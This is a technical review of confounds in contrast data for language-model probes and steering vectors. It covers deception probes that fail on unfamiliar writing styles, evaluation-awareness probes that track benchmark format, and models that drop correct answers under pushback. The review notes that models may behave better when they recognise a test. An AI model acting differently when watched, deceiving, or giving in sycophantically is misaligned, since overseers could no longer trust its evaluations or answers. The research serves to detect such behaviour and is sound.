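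An unofficial summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives further details. The eight test styles included pirate speech, Shakespearean English, slang and formal academic prose. On these styles, the probes trained on neutral text averaged 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, in the 27B model. The researchers then retrained the probes on neutral text plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The scores before and after retraining come from different mixtures of styles, but that difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.485 to 0.983.

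This differs from the topic skew in the earlier examples. If the honest and deceptive training texts have the same neutral style, style cancels from their difference of means and can't help a classifier separate them. The probe becomes unreliable if the style changes and the features it relied on no longer indicate deception.

If pirate speech added 5 to the probe score of every text, honest or deceptive, as in the additive model, a fixed threshold would produce false alarms, but the AUROC within pirate speech would stay the same because the ranking would not change. A collapse in AUROC within a single style therefore means that changing the style affects the scores of honest and deceptive texts differently. The successful retraining suggests that the activations still contained usable information about the label, and that probes trained on one style had relied on features that did not carry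 over to other styles.

The recovered probe probably detects the instruction to deceive more than the act of deceiving, and training on more styles would not change that. According to the same summary, the contrast again used instructions to answer honestly or falsely, and the model may have answered correctly in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive. A probe with an AUROC of 0.998 on these labels must also give high scores to most of those correct answers.

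*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* looked for the cause inside the probes. The researchers divided the activations into principal components. A language model then read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and judged whether the component seemed to represent a general form of deception. A probe using only the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using an ideal choice of components on a test about insider trading, and 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance. The directions with the largest weights in the original probe appeared to encode surface features of its training data. This agrees with the result on styles, but the smaller gain on the second test leaves most of that failure unexplained.

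### Format and authorship

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere, so researchers have tried to find this distinction in its activations. They often compare benchmark questions with requests from real users. But these also differ in format, since benchmark questions may list four lettered options while users mostly write free-form text.

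Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. She built four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two were benchmark questions and user requests in their usual formats, 1,076 of each, with matched length distributions. For the third, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable user requests in benchmark format, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth contained tests in conversational format, taken from the opening lines of dialogues in a reasoning benchmark.

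She first trained a probe the usual way, on the benchmark questions and the unaltered user requests. She then trained a second on all four sets, so that each format occurred with both purposes. The table gives the share of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Ordinary training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
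| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's output depended almost entirely on format. Giving user requests a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so general formality does not explain the result. At first, some rewritten requests mistakenly included answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe flagged from 55–70% to 94–95%.

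The second probe's good scores don't establish that it detects evaluation in general, because Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources it was trained on. The probe could have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset, or DeepSeek's way of writing multiple-choice questions, since DeepSeek had processed only the user requests. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Those prompts exist to test models, so a general detector of evaluation should arguably have flagged some of them.

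A lie detector can score very well using authorship alone. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that reads text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) instead of activations. Its recall, the share of deceptive texts it caught, fell from 89% to 2% once the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

Even when the format is controlled, the words that announce the test remain a possible confound. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. He used the same task text in every pair, so that only the framing could differ, and computed a difference of means for each pair in ten models.

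Vectors built from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while vectors from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37. All the framings shared 27.3% of the variance in direction, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. More tasks would not have helped, because a vector built from a single task already had a similarity of 0.99 to the one built from all of them. The vectors were highly reproducible but still depended on a confound. The exact figures would differ with other framings, and a narrower choice of framings would probably have made the vectors more similar.

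The choice of framing also changed whether the vector seemed to work better in larger models. Across 36 pairs of framings, the correlation between model size and how well the vector separated test prompts from user requests ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Each correlation used only four Qwen2.5 models, too few to establish a trend, but two research groups could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different words.

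Noël also found a confound in the test set, which compares multiple-choice questions with real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. For vectors released by an earlier study, he estimated how high a vector without the concept would score by keeping the same prompt pairs but randomly switching which side of each pair counted as positive. The score was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, and the resulting vectors reached 70–116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the random switches averaged 0.220 and 0.203 with two prompt formats.

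Even a meaningless vector can score above zero when the best layer is picked and the sign is ignored, and the strong surface differences in the test set can raise its score further. Zero is therefore a misleading baseline. These results concern the measurement, and Noël does not conclude that models fail to represent evaluation.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a more closely matched contrast set. The two prompts in each of its 16 pairs had the same task and were matched in style, length and topic, and only the wording indicated a test or ordinary use. The paper describes the resulting probe as unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching does reduce the risk of a format confound, but Noël's tasks were identical character for character and his vectors still depended heavily on the framing. Some of the specific wording will average out if the 16 pairs express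 the difference in varied ways, but not if they all mention a "benchmark" or "test".

Format confounds the probes, but the models may also use it as a cue themselves. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts as evaluation or ordinary use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details such as made-up names. In models with about 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

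Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so they also estimated each token's influence on the classification in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. If small models do judge by format, a vector that contains format represents part of how they recognise tests, but it would still be a poor measure of whether a model understands a prompt's purpose.

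### From probes to steering vectors

How much a probe's confound carries over to steering depends on how the researcher computed the probe. Noël's vectors are differences of means, so two people who built steering vectors from different framings of an evaluation would add quite different vectors to the model's activations. At a cosine similarity of 0.37, only about 14% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, though the remaining 86% could have little effect on the output if the later layers don't respond to it.

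Devbunova used a trained classifier, but in her ordinary training data, every evaluation prompt had benchmark format and no other prompt did, so a difference of means from the same prompts would contain the full difference in format. She did not test steering, so it remains open how much such a vector would change what the model writes.

The style failures apply less directly to steering. Style did not differ between the two sides of the training data, so the difference of their means should not push the output toward any particular style. But the failures suggest that a deception vector built from neutral text might have a weaker or different effect on pirate speech or slang. The deception probe experiments described above don't show whether this happens, because they only read the activations.

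Singh and Chaudhary tested steering against evaluation awareness. They computed difference-of-means vectors from 204 prompts and subtracted them at four layers while six models classified 200 prompts that the models had confidently identified as tests. On average, steering changed 27% of the answers from test to ordinary use. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording and format changed 48%, and doing both changed about 71%. Rewriting had more effect than steering in all six models, although the difference was small in the largest Gemma model (40.5% against 39%).

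These results fit the idea that format strongly influences the classification. They don't show that steering changed how the models represented the prompts' purpose, because a vector that only made the answer "deployment" more likely would also have changed the classifications. The cross-rule transfer test suggests a control, which is to steer the models on other questions that use the same two answer words, including questions they already answer correctly with "evaluation", and count how many answers change.

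Successful steering is also weak evidence that a vector is free of confounds. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from all seven of their prompt types had the intended effect on average, even though they often pointed in different directions. Each vector could have captured enough of the behaviour to work while also including features specific to its prompt type. A failed steering test doesn't prove that a probe relied on a confound either, because a good probe can steer badly even when no confound is present.

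## Designing contrast data in which only the concept varies

A user can prevent many of these confounds by giving both sides of the contrast the same topics, wording and format. In the formality example, that means adding formal texts about football and informal texts about legal matters. Suppose the user has 200 texts, with the counts below.

| | Skewed: legal | Skewed: football | Balanced: legal | Balanced: football |
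|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Informal | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

As in the earlier 90/20 example, the difference of means from the skewed set contains the formality step C plus 0.7 of the legal step T, whereas T cancels in the balanced set.

The original dataset was more extreme, with 100 formal legal letters, 100 informal football messages and nothing in the other two cells. The average activation is b + C + T for the legal letters and b for the football messages, so we can recover only the sum C + T from the data. If that sum is (2, 3), the formality step C could be (2, 0) and the legal step T (0, 3), or the other way round, and both fit the data equally well. Adding formal football texts would let us find C, by subtracting the average activation for informal football texts from the average for formal ones.

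The user can also correct for the skew without new texts by computing one difference of means within the legal texts and another within the football texts, then averaging the two. This removes T but adds noise, because the ten formal football texts now count as much as the 90 formal legal ones. The averaged vector is about as noisy as one from 92 balanced texts. Comparing the two differences also shows whether formality has the same step in both topics, as the additive model assumes.

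### Every topic with every value of the concept

Researchers can fill all the cells by writing several versions of each item. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, had a language model list 100 subjects and put each into a template with both values of the concept, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The subject and the sentence structure cancel, but the words "happy" and "sad" remain. These words have a strong influence here because Zeng and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which is the emotion word.

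The resulting vectors seem to represent more than those words, since they also changed images. In UniAR, which generates both text and images, vectors from text had on average 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images, when applied at the middle layers. When a vector for formal language was applied, the people in the images wore more formal clothes. Clothing would be a confound if the vector were meant to represent only formal wording, but not if it were meant to represent formality in general.

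Pairing also reduces sampling noise. Two texts that share most of their wording also share much of the random variation in their activations, which cancels when you subtract one from the other. In the earlier noise example, 50 unrelated texts per side gave a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the concept. If 90% of the noise variance is common to both texts in a pair, 50 pairs give 0.98, the same as with 500 unrelated texts per side.

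The user must also decide whether the negative texts should express the opposite of the concept or leave it out. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with "This film is wonderful", which a user could contrast with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". Suppose that expressing any opinion adds a vector E to the activations, while praise adds P and criticism subtracts it. The contrast with "awful" gives 2P, and the contrast with the running time gives E + P, so the second vector would make text more opinionated as well as more positive. But if the model represents praise and criticism as separate directions, the vector from the contrast with "awful" also steers away from criticism.

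Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts to study conceptors, which are filters that keep many directions at different strengths instead of a single vector. Each sentiment or policy topic has two opposing versions and two neutral ones. In all 40 comparisons for sentiment and politics, directions fitted to the opinionated sentences preserved the contrast better than directions fitted to the same number of neutral sentences on the same topics, so the shared topics cannot explain the whole result. In separate amplification experiments, conceptors fitted to opposites strengthened both sides of a concept more consistently than conceptors fitted to its presence and absence.

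### One prefix with two completions

Another way to hold the topic fixed is to begin both texts with the same words. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) completes the prefix "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" with either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations for the prefix are identical in both texts, and only the completions can contribute to the difference.

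The contrast still includes every difference between the completions. The giraffe example also contrasts an animal with weather, and the ground with the sky. Dixon and colleagues warn that a single prompt and completion captures features specific to their wording, so they average over many items. But if every alternative to the giraffe were inanimate, averaging would not remove the difference between animals and inanimate things, so some of the alternatives would have to be other animals.

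Dixon and colleagues use these items to choose data for steering rather than to compute a vector directly. They measure how much more probability the model assigns to one completion than the other, then estimate how much each text in a larger dataset would affect that difference. Texts with more influence get more weight in steering. They divide each completion's log-probability by its number of tokens because longer completions tend to have lower probabilities.

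Panickssery and colleagues use the same design in their multiple-choice contrasts, where the completion is a single letter. Pairs of true and false answers to the same question, covered in the next section, also follow this design.

### One input with and without an instruction

The contrast can also come from instructing the model. A user might record activations for "Reply to this invitation" and "Reply to this invitation formally". Subtracting the first from the second cancels the topic but leaves C + I, where C is the concept, formality, and I is the effect of receiving any style instruction. Steering with this vector might make the model formal and also make it behave as if someone had asked for a special style.

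Giving both sides of a pair an instruction removes most of the effect of simply having an instruction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) puts each prompt into the same template twice, once with an instruction to express the behaviour and once with an instruction to suppress it, and uses about 50 such pairs per behaviour. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "Required Style: FRIENDLY" on one side and "Required Style: DEFAULT" on the other, with the same topic above both. This design cancels the topic and the layout of the instruction. However, every style vector still contains the general difference between a special style and the default, so vectors for different styles could be similar for that reason alone.

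Another remedy is to leave the instruction out when recording activations. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) had a model answer each prompt normally and again under an instruction, for example to pursue a wrong line of reasoning before correcting itself. It then paired both answers with the original prompt, without the instruction. Attention can't bring in the instruction's words if they are absent, although the answer may still contain traces of them, such as an opening phrase that acknowledges the request.

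Answers to different instructions may also differ in length. When Cho and colleagues compared styles, they first generated five neutral replies to each message, then asked for every later reply to have about the same number of words.

Even at similar lengths, asking for one style changed others. Cho and colleagues tested 13 styles in eight models and two kinds of conversation. A judge model compared styled replies with neutral ones on the 12 styles that the instruction had not mentioned. If those styles had stayed the same, the styled reply would have won about 50% of the time, but the win rates differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. For example, in everyday conversation, the judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's friendly replies more professional than its neutral ones in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. A vector built from such replies would probably include some loss of professionalism,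 however well the user matched the prompts. Cho and colleagues built their own vectors from the prompts alone, so the replies could not add this confound, but the model may still associate the same styles internally.

### One input with and without an adapter

Some styles rarely come in matched texts. Few scientific explanations, for example, exist in both an expert and a beginner's version. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) does without matched texts by comparing two versions of the model on the same text. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter.

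For formality, they train one adapter on formal texts and another on informal texts, which need not cover the same topics. The training objective pulls together the activations of texts in the same style and pushes apart those of texts in different styles. They then run each formal text through the model with and without the formal adapter and subtract one result from the other. They do the same for the informal texts with the informal adapter and reverse the sign. Finally, they reduce these differences to a few principal components and take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that unusual texts have little influence. (They record and steer the output of the feed-forward part, before it joins the residual stream.)

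If the text is a letter about a contract, both runs use the same letter, so its topic cancels. The adapter's change remains, including anything it learned besides style. If all the formal training texts were legal and all the informal ones were about football, the adapters could meet the training objective by separating the topics. The formal adapter might then add legal content to any text. The user no longer has to match the recorded texts, but still has to avoid confounds in the training data.

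A finetuned model's activations can reveal its training topic even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with their originals on ordinary web text. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, and others gave risky financial advice. An AI agent given interpretations of the activation differences and five queries to the models identified the broad training objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the interpretations did so in 39% of cases with 50 queries. Steering with the differences also produced text similar to the training data.

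*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text, where the activation difference identified the training domain in all 12 cases. These models were not trained with the objective in *Causal-Steer*, so the results show that *Causal-Steer* vectors could contain topic, but not how much they contain. Minder and colleagues removed most of the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data, but this sometimes weakened what the model was meant to learn, most clearly in a small Llama model.

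On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4.1 rated text steered toward formality with Wang, Yao and Chen's adapters at 8.61 for formality and 9.84 for relevance, compared with 6.83 and 9.05 for contrastive activation addition. The adapters' advantage was much smaller when steering toward informality, with a formality rating of 2.22 compared with 2.30. The high relevance is some evidence against a strong topic confound, though relevance ratings might miss a mild one.

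The subtraction on identical inputs accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test on the difficulty of explanations, leaving it out lowered the rating for complex text from 8.42 to 7.90 and raised the rating for simple text from 2.77 to 2.85. Steering toward either complexity or formality also increased the other. Wang, Yao and Chen attribute this to a natural association between the two styles, but a confound in the training data could also cause it.

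### Word-association pairs

A concept such as "bank" has no obvious pair of contrasting answers. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues instead build the contrast from clues in a word-guessing game. For a vector that leads from "treasury" to "bank", both prompts include the clues "money" and "finance". The positive prompt adds "teller" and "account", while the negative one adds "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues keep the topic the same, and the added clues point to either "bank" or "treasury". Neither prompt contains the answer.

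The program builds these pairs in several steps:

1. It looks up words related to the target in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and GPT-4o keeps those that are easy to confuse with the target without being synonyms.
2. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words.
3. A rule-based filter removes lists that contain the answer, a near-synonym or a vague word such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
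4. GPT-4o checks that both lists concern the same subject area and have a similar style and difficulty.
5. A classifier tests whether the model's activations separate the positive lists from the negative ones, and the program discards material with an AUROC below 0.70.
6. The program merges near-duplicates, leaving about 130 pairs.

The checks on subject and style remove clear confounds. In one rejected pair, the target was "airport" and the related word was "harbor", but some of the clues were about railways. In another, one list contained only nouns and the other contained whole definitions.

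The classifier step had the largest effect on steering. Without it, the average score on prompts about the target word fell from 1.28 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2. But a confound would also help the classifier separate the lists, so this step is only safe if the earlier ones have removed the confounds.

The distinguishing clues can still differ in more than the intended way. The clues for "clinic" include "checkup" and "outpatient", while those for "hospital" include "emergency" and "ward". The vector might therefore make a medical scene less urgent as well as move it to a clinic. That may be acceptable, since urgency is part of how the two words differ in use.

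Wang and colleagues also compared their design with multiple-choice contrasts on two behaviours, refusal and honesty (as opposed to sycophancy). The relevant prompts were harmful requests or misleading claims, where the model should refuse or disagree. The unrelated prompts were harmless requests and reasonable opinions, where it should do neither. The table gives the average score for the target behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, again from 0 to 2.

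| Vector | Refusal, relevant | Refusal, unrelated | Honesty, relevant | Honesty, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word-association | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The word-association vectors had a stronger effect where it was wanted and scored about half as high where it was not. This is consistent with the multiple-choice vectors containing a general tendency to refuse or disagree. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast's format, because each word-association vector also averages over three negative behaviours (for refusal, complying, explaining and role-playing). Wang and colleagues call the results for behaviours preliminary.

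### Choosing what to subtract

Some concepts come with several other properties, and texts with all of those properties but not the concept may be hard to find. Formal letters, for example, are often long, polite and impersonal. A user could collect several groups of informal texts that each share one of these properties, such as long chatty messages, polite text messages and impersonal notes in slang. Kialy and colleagues used a control of this kind, literal sentences that share their vocabulary with the slang sentences. A later section describes how researchers have applied the same principle to emotion and pain. Wu and colleagues use one such control only for testing, with texts that contain a word related to the concept but in another sense. If the concept is finance, for example, the word might be "bank" in the sense of a riverbank.

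These controls remove only part of a confound from a difference of means. Suppose every formal text is long, polite and impersonal, and each informal text has exactly one of these properties, in three equal groups. Each property then appears in all of the formal texts and a third of the informal ones, so two-thirds of its effect on the activations remains in the vector. To cancel completely, each property would have to appear in only a third of the formal texts too. The controls do prevent a classifier from fully separating the two sets by any one property, although it could still count how many are present. They are most useful for testing, because the scores of the separate groups show which properties the vector responds to.

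Another option is to subtract the average activation for many other concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) records the activation for "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with each of 100 other words. This removes the prompt's contribution and whatever the words have in common. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* recommends this kind of centring as a simpler alternative to writing many contrasting prompts for each concept.

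Using many words also keeps any one of them from contributing much. If all word steps have the same length and are at right angles to each other, subtracting one other word gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the concept is only 0.71. The similarity is 0.91 with five words and 0.995 with 100. The results of *AutoLexSteer* are consistent with this. Vectors toward the same target from different related words had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and averaging five of them raised the score on prompts about the target from 1.28 to 1.46.

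Centring does not remove what a concept shares with only some of the other concepts. The 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* came from 20 categories of words, and their pairwise cosine similarities had a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Random directions in a space of the same dimension would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. Some of the vectors are therefore still closely related, perhaps because vectors from the same category share a component. Centring also does not remove a topic skew in the concept's own texts. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduced such a skew, the steering score of centred vectors fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

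### The costs of generated and matched data

Generated texts contain patterns typical of the model that wrote them. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and the model to be steered wrote the negative ones, so the two sets differ in author as well as concept. They also differ in genre, since the positive texts for a programming concept are all about code, while only about 15% of the negative texts are. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts for every concept, subtracting the average of all the positive sets would cancel the patterns common to its writing.

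Having one model write both sides avoids the problem more directly. *VSPO* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite a small model's answers toward two opposite versions of a property. Zeng and colleagues similarly edited each picture toward both happiness and sadness and paired the two edited versions, so traces of editing should largely cancel. A writer's habits can still enter the vector if they depend on the concept. For example, if the model starts every formal answer with "I hope this message finds you well" and no informal one, that phrase becomes part of the vector. Using several writers would dilute its effect.

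Matching can also remove part of the concept. Formal texts tend to have longer sentences and rarer words, so matching both exactly may leave only a small part of what makes a text formal. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that topic-matched contrasts gave purer directions in one model architecture, but that they had no useful effect on behaviour.

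A smaller difference between the two sides does not necessarily make steering worse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between the size of that difference and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. The user can compensate for the shorter vector by raising α, but this also scales up the sampling error. In the earlier example with 50 unrelated texts per side, shrinking the concept step from 2 to 0.5 would lower the vector's cosine similarity with the concept from 0.84 to 0.36. With 50 pairs that share 90% of their noise variance, the similarity at a step of 0.5 would be 0.78.

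## Testing a vector on topics it was not built from

Matched data cancels only the differences that the user thought to match. To check whether a topic got into the vector anyway, the user can test the vector on topics that were not used to build it. Each topic needs both positive and negative texts, and all of its texts are used either to build the vector or to test it. For the formality vector, the user might collect formal and informal texts about law, football, cooking and travel, build the vector from the first three topics, and see whether it separates the formal travel texts from the informal ones. Legal content in the vector should not help with this test, since none of the travel texts are about law.

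### Leaving out one topic at a time

A single test topic could be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-topic-out scoring therefore uses each topic in turn as the test:

1. Set aside all the texts on one topic.
2. Compute the difference of means from the other topics, and use only those topics to choose the layer and any other settings.
3. Take the dot product of the vector with each text on the topic set aside, and compute the AUROC within that topic.
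4. Repeat this for every topic and average the results.

The same division works for steering. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds each direction for one group of prompts from seven of eight scenario types, and steers the model only on prompts that were not used to build it.

The AUROC in step 3 compares texts only with others on the same topic. A pooled AUROC also compares texts across topics, such as formal football texts with informal legal ones, so a vector can score higher by separating topics with more positives from those with fewer. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports both measures, with questions in place of topics. On TruthfulQA, an existing detector called HARP had a pooled AUROC of 0.775 on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but an AUROC of 0.678 for separating correct from hallucinated answers to the same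 question. This gap appeared even though no question was in both the training and the test data.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for a general concept of political sensitivity by leaving out one topic at a time. He used 24 prompts on six topics sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and paired each with a control prompt on another subject. Classifiers trained on five topics and tested on the sixth had an average accuracy of 93.8–100% in eight models. Two topics had only one pair of prompts each, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. In six of the models, however, the average accuracy over the middle and later layers was within six percentage points of the best layer's.

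### Why random splits leak

If the user instead splits the texts at random, the same topics appear on both sides, and any topic skew in the construction data recurs in the test. In the earlier example, where a topic appears in 90% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones, a vector containing only the topic step, and none of the concept, would get an AUROC of 0.85 on a random split. (In 72% of positive-negative pairs, only the positive text is on the topic. Another 26% are ties, which count as half.) On a new topic, the same vector would get 0.5.

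*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a realistic case in which an essay's topic can reveal the writer's level, because language exams tell learners what to write about. The researchers held out whole collections of essays, which lowers the score of a probe that relies on topic. They point out that this leaves the confound in the training data, so a user who sees a poor score still has to fix the vector.

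Near-copies cause a second kind of leak. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an AUROC close to 1.0 on a control that should have contained nothing to detect. Some short or formulaic responses had identical activations, and the random split put copies on both sides. Keeping all copies on the same side removed the leak.

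Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets can instead push accuracy below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split often put one text of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test text was nearly a copy of a training text with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when pairs were kept together.

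Random splits don't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary split with one that keeps all variants of a problem together, and the two AUROCs differ by at most 0.003 in five models. But the user can only learn whether the split matters by running the stricter test, even when topics are balanced. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that balancing the topics of website homepages removed the topic confound but not the leak between entries from the same snapshot of a site.

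### Shuffling the labels within topics

A vector might get an AUROC of 0.60 on held-out topics by chance. To check how likely that is, the user can shuffle the positive and negative labels within each topic, rebuild the vector and repeat the whole test. Doing this many times gives a null distribution, the distribution of scores to expect when the labels are random. If the user reports the best of several layers, they must also take the best layer from each shuffled run.

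Shuffling labels across topics would also break any link between topic and label. A topic confound would then raise the real score but not the shuffled ones, and the user could mistake it for the concept. Shuffling within topics keeps the number of positives in each topic the same, so a pooled score that comes from topic alone also appears in the null distribution. If the AUROC is computed within held-out topics, the shuffled scores should centre on 0.5, and their spread shows how far above 0.5 the real score has to be.

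Shuffled labels also show why a high score on the construction data is weak evidence for a vector. Frank trained his classifier on randomly labelled prompts in Qwen3-8B and still got 100% accuracy on the training prompts at most layers, because 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions can be separated however they are labelled. The classifiers trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate on prompts outside the training set.

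### A direction for giving in to pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil combined these checks in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in one of four ways, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming to be an expert. Qwen abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama did so 43.1% of the time. They looked for a direction in the activations just before the second answer that would show whether the model was about to switch or keep its answer.

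Here each question counts as a topic. Models switch more often on difficult questions, so a plain difference of means would also contain the subject matter of those questions. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used questions on which the model had switched under some challenges and held under others, 48 for Qwen and 40 for Llama. They subtracted the average "hold" activation from the average "switch" activation within each question, then averaged the differences across questions.

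They scored each question with a direction computed from the other questions, and repeated this 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure on prompts with and without a challenge, which were certain to differ. They decided in advance to count a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

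In a pilot with Qwen, using 26 switches and 26 holds from 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.814 on the data used to build it, and 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer. On held-out questions, the score was 0.53. Each text's own noise is part of the average for its side, which pushes its score in the right direction whatever its label means. The effect shrinks as the number of texts grows. At the chosen layer, the AUROC on the construction data was 0.79 with 52 texts and 0.62 with 355. The final results were:

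| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the construction data | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled average plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, on held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both directions failed. Qwen's score of 0.582 is slightly above the shuffled threshold, but this is weak evidence even for a small effect. A standard deviation estimated from 20 shuffles is uncertain by about 16%, enough to move the threshold above the score. The shuffled scores also averaged 0.504, which suggests that Aamir and Bin Adil did not pick the best of Qwen's 28 layers for each shuffle as they did for the real labels.

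The wording of the challenges remained a confound in the data. Within a question, the switches and holds came from different challenges, and in Qwen, simple doubt caused more switches than an emotional appeal did. The wording could therefore have affected the direction, but that would more likely have raised the score than lowered it.

The positive control shows that the procedure works, but not that it would find a subtle direction, since prompts with and without a challenge also differ in length and format. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the shuffled thresholds, so a moderately strong direction at this position should have been detectable. Larger models, other token positions and the outputs of single attention heads (subunits of the attention part) remain untested.

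The AUROC threshold of 0.70 is sensible for a probe, but it might be too strict for a steering vector. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, some difference-of-means vectors with AUROCs as low as 0.60 still steered the model. Aamir and Bin Adil planned to test whether their direction affected behaviour only if it met the threshold. It didn't, so they did not find out whether it affected behaviour.

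### Topic clusters in a cancer centre's search queries

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, used the same approach to judge how urgently a patient needs help. They used text embeddings of whole queries instead of the residual stream, but still computed their directions as differences of means. Their data came from 79,658 Czech search queries on a cancer centre's website, which they grouped into topic clusters. Without controls, a probe could learn that queries about liver metastases are serious and those about parking are not.

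Řeháček and colleagues defined scales from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. For the two urgency scales, a language model rewrote real queries at higher grades while keeping the topic, length and register, and another model checked the new grade. They assigned each cluster of queries as a whole to training, validation or testing. A matched original was available for 79% of the most urgent queries on the medical scale and 54% on the psychological one. For nearly all the others, they subtracted the average of the grade-0 queries in the same cluster.

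Two oncologists graded 90 real queries for the main test. The measure of agreement was quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The probe scored 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, while the oncologists scored 0.78 and 0.96 against each other. The probe's scores are somewhat optimistic because Řeháček and colleagues used the same queries to choose the best combination of embedding model and instruction.

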